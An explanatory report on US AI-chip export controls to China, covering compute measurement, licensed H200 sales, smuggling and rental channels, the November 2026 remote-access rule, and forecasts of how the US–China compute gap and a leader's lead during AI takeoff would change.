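# How chip export controls affect a national AI project's compute growth, its takeoff timeline and the leader's lead

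## What does the question mean, and how are chips, leads and takeoff measured?

Chip export controls are government rules that limit the sale of computer chips to buyers in other countries. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the processors used to train and run advanced AI models, with China as the main target. The controls restrict Chinese developers' supply of chips without ending it. Some chips arrive under licence, some are smuggled and some are made in Chinese factories. Chinese companies also rent data centres abroad and use the chips there remotely.

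How much export controls matter depends on a chain of effects. The controls influence how many chips each side receives. Accumulated deliveries produce a ratio of American to Chinese compute, the processing power developers use to train models, run experiments and operate finished models. That ratio contributes to the lead American developers hold today. The lead may then widen or shrink during takeoff, the period from AI that automates most AI research to AI far beyond human experts. An effect can fade or grow at each step, so an estimate that is right for chips delivered may be badly wrong for months of lead.

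People care about the lead for two reasons. First, a state with much better AI than its rival may gain a military, intelligence or economic edge. In the Federal Register (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that writes the chip rules, cited the need to maintain American technological superiority even as it loosened its policy, so that goal alone doesn't determine how strict the controls should be. Second, a lead gives a developer time. A developer six months ahead could use some of those months to test a dangerous system before building the next one and still be in front. But its nearest competitor may be in its own country. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips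 and AI capabilities. Both companies are American, so unless they slowed down together, neither could use a lead over China to be more cautious without losing ground to the other.

### What developers do with chips

A frontier developer needs chips for three kinds of research work. The first is training runs, which adjust the billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. This takes an enormous number of multiplications, which chips can do in parallel. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that a large run of 2024 occupied 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for four months. The second is experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test a new design or method before researchers commit a large run to it. The third is running AI models as researchers, because every copy that writes code or analyses results occupies chips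 while it works.

With a fixed number of chips, a developer can run many slow copies of an AI researcher or fewer fast ones. Dean calculated this trade-off for a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 units of a hypothetical 2027 chip. The chips could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (word fragments) a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

His forecast of how a leading developer would divide its compute shows why experiments deserve special attention. The compute not used for experiments goes to serving customers and other work.

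| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |

Dean called these figures a best guess, and the 2027 column assumes the scenario's very fast progress. Total compute also grows, from the equivalent of 250,000 H100s to 15 million, so the experiment budget rises from about 10,000 H100s to more than 5 million. Dean says the share for AI researchers stays low because a developer that can copy them soon has more researchers than it has chips to test their ideas on. A project short of chips would reach that limit earlier. Much of the later analysis of takeoff depends on how strongly this limit constrains research.

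Running AI researchers is already a fast-growing use of chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

### Counting chips

US regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

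TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the export-control thresholds, at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the highest value is used. The calculation excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros.

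Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same processing performance. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing any amount of TPP by 15,800 therefore converts it to H100e. For example, under the remote-access rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold is about 760 H100e. TechCrunch calculated about 750, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The world's stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the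 AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI converts by peak 8-bit speed and Dean converts by TPP, but the two methods agree for any chip whose TPP is highest at 8 bits.

Both units leave out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. A model generating text has to reread its parameters and the stored results of earlier tokens for every new token, so a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The standard example is Nvidia's H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as essentially an H100 with more and better memory. The two chips have the same processing performance, so the H200 counts as one H100e, although its memory is about 1.4 times as fast and it runs trained models better.

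This gap between arithmetic and memory has widened for years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years or more to double. Speed therefore rises about fivefold in the time bandwidth takes to double. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers both, with a TPP limit of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

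A total in H100e also leaves out the links between chips. Large models run on many chips at once, which must constantly exchange results, so the total can overstate the largest training run a developer could attempt. OpenAI rented chips from at least three providers in 2024, and Dean reckoned that it probably could not have combined them in a training run much larger than its single cluster of about 100,000 chips.

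A different problem is that TPP can understate the benefit of low-precision formats. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a chip that performs twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8 has the same TPP at both, though a developer whose model tolerates 4-bit numbers gets up to twice the work out of it. IFP's estimates of the American compute advantage therefore vary with how widely developers adopt the 4-bit format. Other comparisons can overstate progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues warned that comparing old chips at 16 bits with new ones at 4 nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

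Together these omissions are large. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) proposes an index of inference, the running of finished models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to worldwide sales and finds that capacity for agents working on long tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. On this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip is worth eight H200s, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index is itself a model, and in a check with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Even so, H100e probably overstates how many AI researchers a country with older chips could run. H100e is a better guide for training, which depends more on raw arithmetic.

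### Stocks and flows, countries and projects

A compute stock is all the chips an actor has in use, and a compute flow is what it adds in a year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the worldwide flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At these rates, most of the stock is less than a year old. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the compute in use at the end of that year had been added during it. A change in deliveries therefore affects the stock quickly.

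A lower level of compute is also easy to confuse with slower growth. Suppose a rival receives half as many chips as the leader each year and both flows grow 2.5-fold annually. The rival's deliveries then trail the leader's by a constant nine months, the time in which the flow doubles. If the rival's deliveries instead grow only twofold a year from the same start, after three years it receives about a quarter of what the leader does, and it falls further behind each year. Reports that controls have "slowed" China can mean either a constant lag or a growing one.

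The compute ratio also depends on who is being compared. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The ratio between the countries is thus about 7 to 1. But no single developer controls all of a country's chips, and much of the world's compute does not serve the top laboratories. Ownership and location are also imperfect guides to who uses the chips. Microsoft owns chips that OpenAI uses, and Dean guessed that around half of the compute outside the United States and China was serving Chinese users in late 2024, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own.

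A national AI project is a single effort in which a state pools most of its country's frontier compute to develop AI. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 gives the leading American company 20% of the world's AI compute and a unified Chinese effort 12%, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. This is only a scenario, but it shows how much the ratio between projects can differ from the ratio between countries.

### Lead and takeoff

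The lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the rival reaching it. Researchers measure it by taking the rival's best current score and finding when the leader first reached that score. In October 2026, Epoch AI did this for cyber skills and found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch compared models that anyone can download with closed ones, so the result doesn't exactly measure the gap between China and the United States. The lead also varies with the skill, so a figure in months means little unless the capability is specified. For example, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics in September but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

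A developer's lead depends on software efficiency as well as chips. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as algorithms improve, and Epoch AI expects it to rise fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier before long. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the developer's software efficiency when using it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations with methods three times as efficient as a chosen baseline counts as 3 × 10²⁶. A rival with half the leader's chips and twice its software efficiency would have the same effective compute as the leader.

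Progress during a takeoff comes mostly from software. In Dean's projection, AI speeds up research fourfold in early 2027 and 2,000-fold by the end of that year, when the systems are superintelligent. The leading company's compute about doubles over the same months, from 7 million to 15 million H100e. Factories and data centres cannot keep pace with such a short takeoff, so a project relies largely on the chips it has at the start.

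A hypothetical example shows how a twofold difference in new chips can produce a smaller difference in total stock. Two countries each hold 4 million H100-equivalents. Over the next year, one receives 4 million more and the other 2 million, a flow ratio of 2. They end the year with 8 million and 6 million, a stock ratio of 1.33. If each country has one project with the same share of the national stock, and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the rival's project is about two and a half months behind in compute.

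If the twofold ratio had held between the projects themselves, the gap would be six months. During takeoff, that ratio would instead affect how fast each project progresses. If having half the compute makes takeoff last 1.5 times as long (an assumed slowdown factor), and the leader needs 12 months, the rival needs 18. A rival that started takeoff six months after the leader would then finish a year after it.

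## What do the export controls let through in late 2026?

As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 if the US Commerce Department grants a licence for the sale. It can also rent more powerful chips in other countries, although a November 2026 rule requires a licence above a low limit. Few of the licensed chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. The Chinese government has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped sending more. Smugglers and front companies supply other chips, but how many is much harder to establish.

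### From the first controls to the H200

The United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The limit applied to chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on the H100 and sold the result to China as the H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test, so the H800 also needed a licence.

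Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese buyers. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which suits it to running trained models. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had issued a much broader rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule) would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting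 GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries had an opening to buy advanced chips. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department left it open for about a year before announcing, one weekend in 2026, that it would enforce the licence requirement for these subsidiaries. The announcement did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

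The US loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. President Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow shipments of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip falls below the rule's limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

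The TPP limit of 21,000 is just high enough to include the chips it was meant to allow. AMD's MI325X, the H200's main American competitor, has a TPP of 20,919, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains off limits.

Financial Express (2026) lists several conditions a seller must meet. It must show that the exports will not take production capacity away from American customers. It can ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to US customers for domestic use. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening who uses the chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

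The testing requirement also gives the US government a way to collect tariff revenue. The chips are made outside the United States, so a seller must import them for testing before exporting them. The import would presumably incur a 25% tariff, according to the legal analysis *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026).

### How many licensed chips arrived

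Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the records for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026), and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). These approvals come from a summary of 21 applications, dated 11 May 2026, so the total leaves out any later ones (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026).

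The department approved all the chips requested by Tencent (150,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). It approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon* (2026). Alibaba therefore accounts for about a third of the 2.5 million chips that companies requested but did not get.

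In processing performance, the approved chips amount to between 880,000 H100e (if all are H200s) and 1.16 million H100e (if all are MI325Xs). China held very roughly 1.5 million H100e at the start of 2026, based on its 10% share of the world's compute and Epoch AI's world total of 15 million. Delivering all the approved chips would have increased China's stock by more than half, and delivering everything the companies requested would have more than tripled it.

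A licence permits a sale but doesn't show that any chips have shipped. U.S. records label the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Around ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

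The cap on shipments could also have held deliveries below the approved total. To send all 879,868 chips to China, the makers would have had to ship about 1.76 million to American customers. If officials count only sales of the same model, this requirement gets harder to meet each year, because the H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips and American buyers are switching to newer models.

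Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Business Today reported that this was about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the quarter before. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, and sales over both quarters would total at most about 140,000.

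That revenue is hard to reconcile with the widely reported figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, which comes from a Reuters report relayed by Financial Express. If Nvidia had earned all its licensed revenue in the two quarters from those chips, it would have received less than $6,000 for each, a small fraction of the normal price. Server makers elsewhere may have bought many of them, with Nvidia recording the revenue under other countries. Nvidia may not yet have counted some as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. According to the same Reuters reporting, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits the revenue figure better.

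American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the 600,000 chips are there under licence, they have already cleared the American controls and still need Chinese import approval. Regulators in Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports because they want Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, according to Indian Express. They could reverse that decision quickly. If they admitted the whole stockpile, China would gain 600,000 H100e, or about 40% of what it had at the start of the year, without any new decision in Washington.

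Further supply from Nvidia has stopped for now. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and had left such sales out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia later confirmed that the halt covered licensed chips, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). AMD's chips have separate licences, and the published totals don't show how many of the approved chips were AMD's.

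The January 2026 licensing policy was a poor predictor of that year's chip deliveries. The United States approved about a quarter of what companies requested, and Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold only a small part of the approved amount. Estimates that assume all permitted sales were delivered will overstate Chinese compute, at least for 2026.

### Smuggling, proxies and rented chips

To get computing power that they could not legally import, Chinese companies could also have chips diverted through a third country, have their own chip designs made in a foreign factory, or rent chips in somebody else's data centre.

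Diversion starts with a sale that looks legal. A company in Malaysia might order servers, supposedly for its own use, and then send them to China. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips after the controls tightened, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Trade statistics don't show how much of this was smuggling, because a server that enters Malaysia counts as an import whether it stays there for a local bank, serves Chinese customers over the internet or is smuggled out.

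The House Foreign Affairs Committee claims, based on licence records, that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its licensed sales to Chinese companies, but the records don't give a quantity. If the claim is right, legal and illegal trade are harder to separate than the totals suggest, because a licensed sale can pass through a company that also handles diverted chips. Nvidia announced in November that a new board-level committee would oversee its national security policies and its compliance with the controls.

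The second route involves chips that no American company designed. A Chinese firm could design an AI processor too advanced for Chinese factories to make in quantity, then have a front company in another country order it from a foreign contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. The manufacturer may not know where the chips will go. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in January 2025 with the due diligence rule whose formula defines TPP. A factory now has to presume that an advanced chip falls under the export controls unless the designer has official approval or the factory can show otherwise. Chips that have already come through this route were difficult to stop, and are difficult to count, because the orders carried another company's name.

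Renting probably mattered more than either. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. The chips never entered China, so these companies could use types of chip that nobody could legally export there.

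The only figure for how much of the compute outside the United States and China serves Chinese users is Dean's guess of about half in late 2024. According to Epoch AI's more recent figures, about 18% of the world's compute is outside the two countries. If half of that still serves Chinese users, they have nearly as much computing power abroad as China has at home. The two figures come from different years and methods, so this result could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even half as much would be several times what Nvidia's licensed sales in 2026 could have delivered.

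### How the November rule works

The US Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 and 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the public has 60 days to comment. It also formally cancels the Diffusion Rule.

The main provision limits how much computing power a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. To see whether the limit applies, a chip seller has to establish three things.

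1. **Who the customers are.** The rule covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another of the countries under a US arms embargo. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.
2. **How much they use.** The limit of 12 million TPP applies to all such customers of a data centre together. With Blackwell chips, 334 B200s are enough to exceed it. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot escape by splitting its chips among several buildings.
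3. **What they use it for.** There is an exemption for systems that only rank, filter or suggest content and products, such as the software that picks the next video in a social media feed. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 10,000 B200s and rents 300 to the Singaporean subsidiary of one Chinese company and 100 to another Chinese company. Each customer is below the limit, but together they use 400 chips with a total of 14.4 million TPP. A supplier that knows this needs a licence to send the data centre additional advanced chips.

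"Knowing" here includes being aware that something is very likely. The supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, officials will presume that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The limit also covers use through a middleman. If a data centre rented chips to a French company that used them to train a model for a Chinese one, the chips would count as serving the Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

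An older provision covers some data centres below the new limit of 12 million TPP. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Officials now say that this always included chips in data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of the computing power. A site with 300 B200s would fall below the new limit, but its chips would need a licence if one Chinese company rented them all.

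This claim about the past surprised lawyers. Many companies had read the 2023 provision as covering the delivery of chips but not their rental. Morrison Foerster calls the government's statements about earlier deals "contestable". Officials still advise companies to report themselves if they broke the 2023 rule as the government interprets it.

The second main provision targets smuggling. Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the user is. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends the government monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except to approved companies. In the Malaysian example, an American operator would be exempt from this requirement but not from the limit on Chinese customers,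 which has no exception for American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

A third provision gives foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls. Their options depend on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is headquartered. Designers from many countries besides China, including Israel, can no longer qualify automatically as "authorized" and need individual approval, according to Holland & Knight.

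### What remains open

The rule has not yet shut down the rental trade. A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will judge each application on its merits, with no presumption of refusal, so the effect depends on how many licences they grant. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", which matters much more to an operator that wants to keep expanding than to one that already has all the chips it needs. WilmerHale also found that the text does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

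Chinese companies can still rent small amounts of computing power without a licence if none of them dominates the site. A developer that rented just under the limit from 100 separate data centres would have about 75,000 H100e. It could not combine them in one large training run, because the sites must not be linked, but it could use them to run many copies of a finished model. It would need 100 operators whose other customers used most of their chips, so this approach seems more useful for topping up a company's supply than for replacing a supplier like Megaspeed.

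American data centres are a larger gap. The new limit applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, as the National Law Review points out. The US government would find these customers easier to monitor than those in Southeast Asia.

The legal basis for limiting rentals is also uncertain. Officials had long advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. They had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give them clear authority over rentals, but Congress has not passed it. A court might allow the government to attach conditions to the chips when they are exported, but not to control what a foreign operator does with them years later. The licence requirement for the five countries looks safer, because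 it governs physical shipments.

The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, will enforce the rule and decide on licences, though it seems not to have wanted the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end.

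Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back". Chinese officials had warned the week before that more chip restrictions would disrupt global supply chains.

The main channels from outside China compare as follows.

| Channel | Evidence of scale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | 879,868 approved by 11 May; $2.4 billion of Nvidia sales in one quarter; about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | Nvidia has stopped shipping; Beijing controls entry to the mainland |
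| Smuggled chips | No direct count; import figures mix them with rented chips | Illegal; five more countries now need licences |
| Chips made abroad through proxies | No direct count | Illegal without a licence; tighter checks on designers |
| Chips rented outside the United States | Dean's guess of half the compute outside the two countries in late 2024 | Licence needed above 12 million TPP; existing providers have until 17 February |
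| Chips rented inside the United States | No estimate | Outside the November rule |

The rows don't add up to a meaningful total, because some cover chips that officials have approved and others cover chips in use. The same chip could also appear in two rows, since one bought for a rental business in Malaysia may later be smuggled into China.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

A study published in November 2026 examined model weights that leading Chinese developers had published. The researchers found numerical patterns that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which no one may export to China, according to Indian Express. American officials and news reports had already accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of using Blackwell chips, and the study presents its results as technical support for those claims.

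The idea is plausible. Chip generations differ in which number formats they handle efficiently. Blackwell chips, for example, support a 4-bit format that Hopper chips lack. Developers usually choose formats that suit their hardware. Each format rounds the weights differently during training, and some of that rounding may survive in the published file.

But a model's format is only indirect evidence of the chip it was trained on. A developer can imitate a newer chip's format in software on older hardware, perhaps so that the model runs well for customers who own the newer chip. It can also train a model on one kind of chip and convert the weights for another before publishing them. The study's conclusion is only as strong as its method for distinguishing these cases from training on Blackwell hardware.

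Even a certain match would not show where the chips were. A developer could have used smuggled Blackwells in China or rented them in Malaysia, and many lawyers thought renting them there was legal before November 2026. The weights also don't show how many chips the developer had, because a small cluster running for a long time can do the same calculations as a large one running briefly. The finding is therefore evidence about the kind of chip Chinese developers can get access to, but it doesn't help estimate their total compute. If it holds up, though, estimates based only on licensed sales will miss some of the best hardware that Chinese developers use.

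## How do estimates of the US–China compute gap change if chip sales are loosened or tightened?

The American advantage in compute grew in 2026, even though the United States had loosened its policy on chip sales that January. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year. Its share rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter summarizing Epoch AI's data. Several forecasters had expected H200 sales to narrow the gap. Their calculations still show how much a given number of chips would change it if Beijing or Washington changed its policy.

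### Why counts of national compute differ

The figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China cover all the compute supplied since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that they come from customs records and estimates of domestic production, so they show where chips ended up. The older figures of 75% and 15%, which are still widely quoted, come from a list of known clusters, which are groups of chips linked to work on the same task. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* got 77.6% and 10.8% from the 482 clusters in Epoch AI's dataset whose location and performance are known.

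The difference between 15% and 10% therefore doesn't show that China's share fell by a third. A list of clusters omits whatever their owners don't disclose. Federal Reserve staff, who used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure (Federal Reserve (2026)).

The size of the gap also depends on the unit. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Counting electricity would also make China look stronger. By IFP's figures, an H200 server needs about 50% more power than a server with Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip, for the same 8-bit speed. Power figures for chips and for whole data centres also can't be compared directly, because a data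 centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Estimates of the gap also depend on whether compute is counted by owner, location or user. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The American share by location is close to that, but it measures something different. For example, Oracle has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese. Its chips would be counted as American by owner, Indonesian by location and Chinese by user.

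Smuggled chips could raise China's share of world compute by several percentage points. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate combines cases of chips diverted on their way to a declared buyer with signs of banned chips on sale inside China, and Epoch AI warns that some of the same chips probably appear in both. If the 10% estimate left out all 660,000, China would have held about 2.2 million H100e at the start of 2026 instead of 1.5 million, or about 14% of the world total. But some of them may already appear in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

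### Unrestricted H200 sales

The most detailed forecast is IFP's, from 7 December 2025, the day before President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales. It compares the compute each country would gain from chips made in 2026, not the total each would have. With no exports or smuggling, IFP expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much as China.

That range comes entirely from the number format. IFP measured compute by the speed of a B300 on 8-bit numbers. The B300 is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers, and IFP assumed that about 70% of American production (all of Nvidia's chips and roughly half of Google's) could use a 4-bit format. If developers used it wherever they could, American compute would be 2.4 times as large (0.7 × 3 + 0.3), which would raise the low end of the range, 21, to about 50. Chinese chips can't calculate in 4 bits, so the Chinese figure stays the same.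 Both ends of the range are based on the same chip shipments, but the higher one depends on developers learning to train and run models in 4 bits without losing too much quality. In late 2025, the industry experts IFP consulted knew of no company training this way at scale.

With unlimited H200 sales, the American compute advantage falls to between 1.3x and 4.0x if developers use 8-bit numbers, or to between 2.1x and 6.7x if American companies fully exploit the 4-bit format. (IFP's summary gives 1.2x as the lowest value.) The spread within each range comes mostly from how much China wants to buy. IFP took Chinese spending from its earlier study of Blackwell sales and calculated how much compute that money would buy if spent on H200s.

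Money spent on H200s would buy about 70% as much computing power as the same money spent on B300s, and IFP's inputs show why. Matching the 8-bit speed of one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. Each H200 server is cheaper, but the buyer has to connect and power more of them. The rough costs below are scaled so that a B300 cluster costs 100.

| Cost | B300 cluster | H200 cluster of equal 8-bit speed |
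|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71 | 87 |
| Networking | 19 | 43 |
| Electricity | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 145 |

Networking accounts for more than half of the extra cost. An H200 cluster delivers about 20% as much performance per dollar as a B300 cluster running at 4-bit precision.

Three more assumptions affect the result. IFP allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies in every scenario. It also assumed that China would still smuggle in some Blackwells, the only chips in its model that let China use the 4-bit format. Finally, it assumed that where factories can't expand, chips made for China take memory and packaging capacity away from chips made for American buyers, which increases the Chinese total and reduces the American one.

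The ratios leave out how well each chip runs finished models. IFP judged the H200 about equal to Blackwell chips per dollar on many such tasks, and up to five times worse on the tasks that suit Blackwells best. Li's index rates one GB300 as worth eight H200s, but that is a comparison per chip. If the GB300 costs about 2.5 times as much as the H200, the price difference IFP used in its own comparison with Blackwells, its advantage is about threefold per dollar, which is within IFP's range.

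### Three million chips or 890,000

Other forecasters started from an assumed number of chips sold. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire considered sales of three million H200s in 2026, a number chosen to roughly match China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He calculated that these sales would at least triple the computing power China could add domestically that year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* expected that China's own factories would need until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest to produce as much computing power as those three million chips.

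*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that exporting about 890,000 chips to China would raise the country's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. The January 2026 rule caps exports at half of American sales, so it would allow about this many if American customers bought a little under two million H200s and AMD MI325Xs in the previous year.

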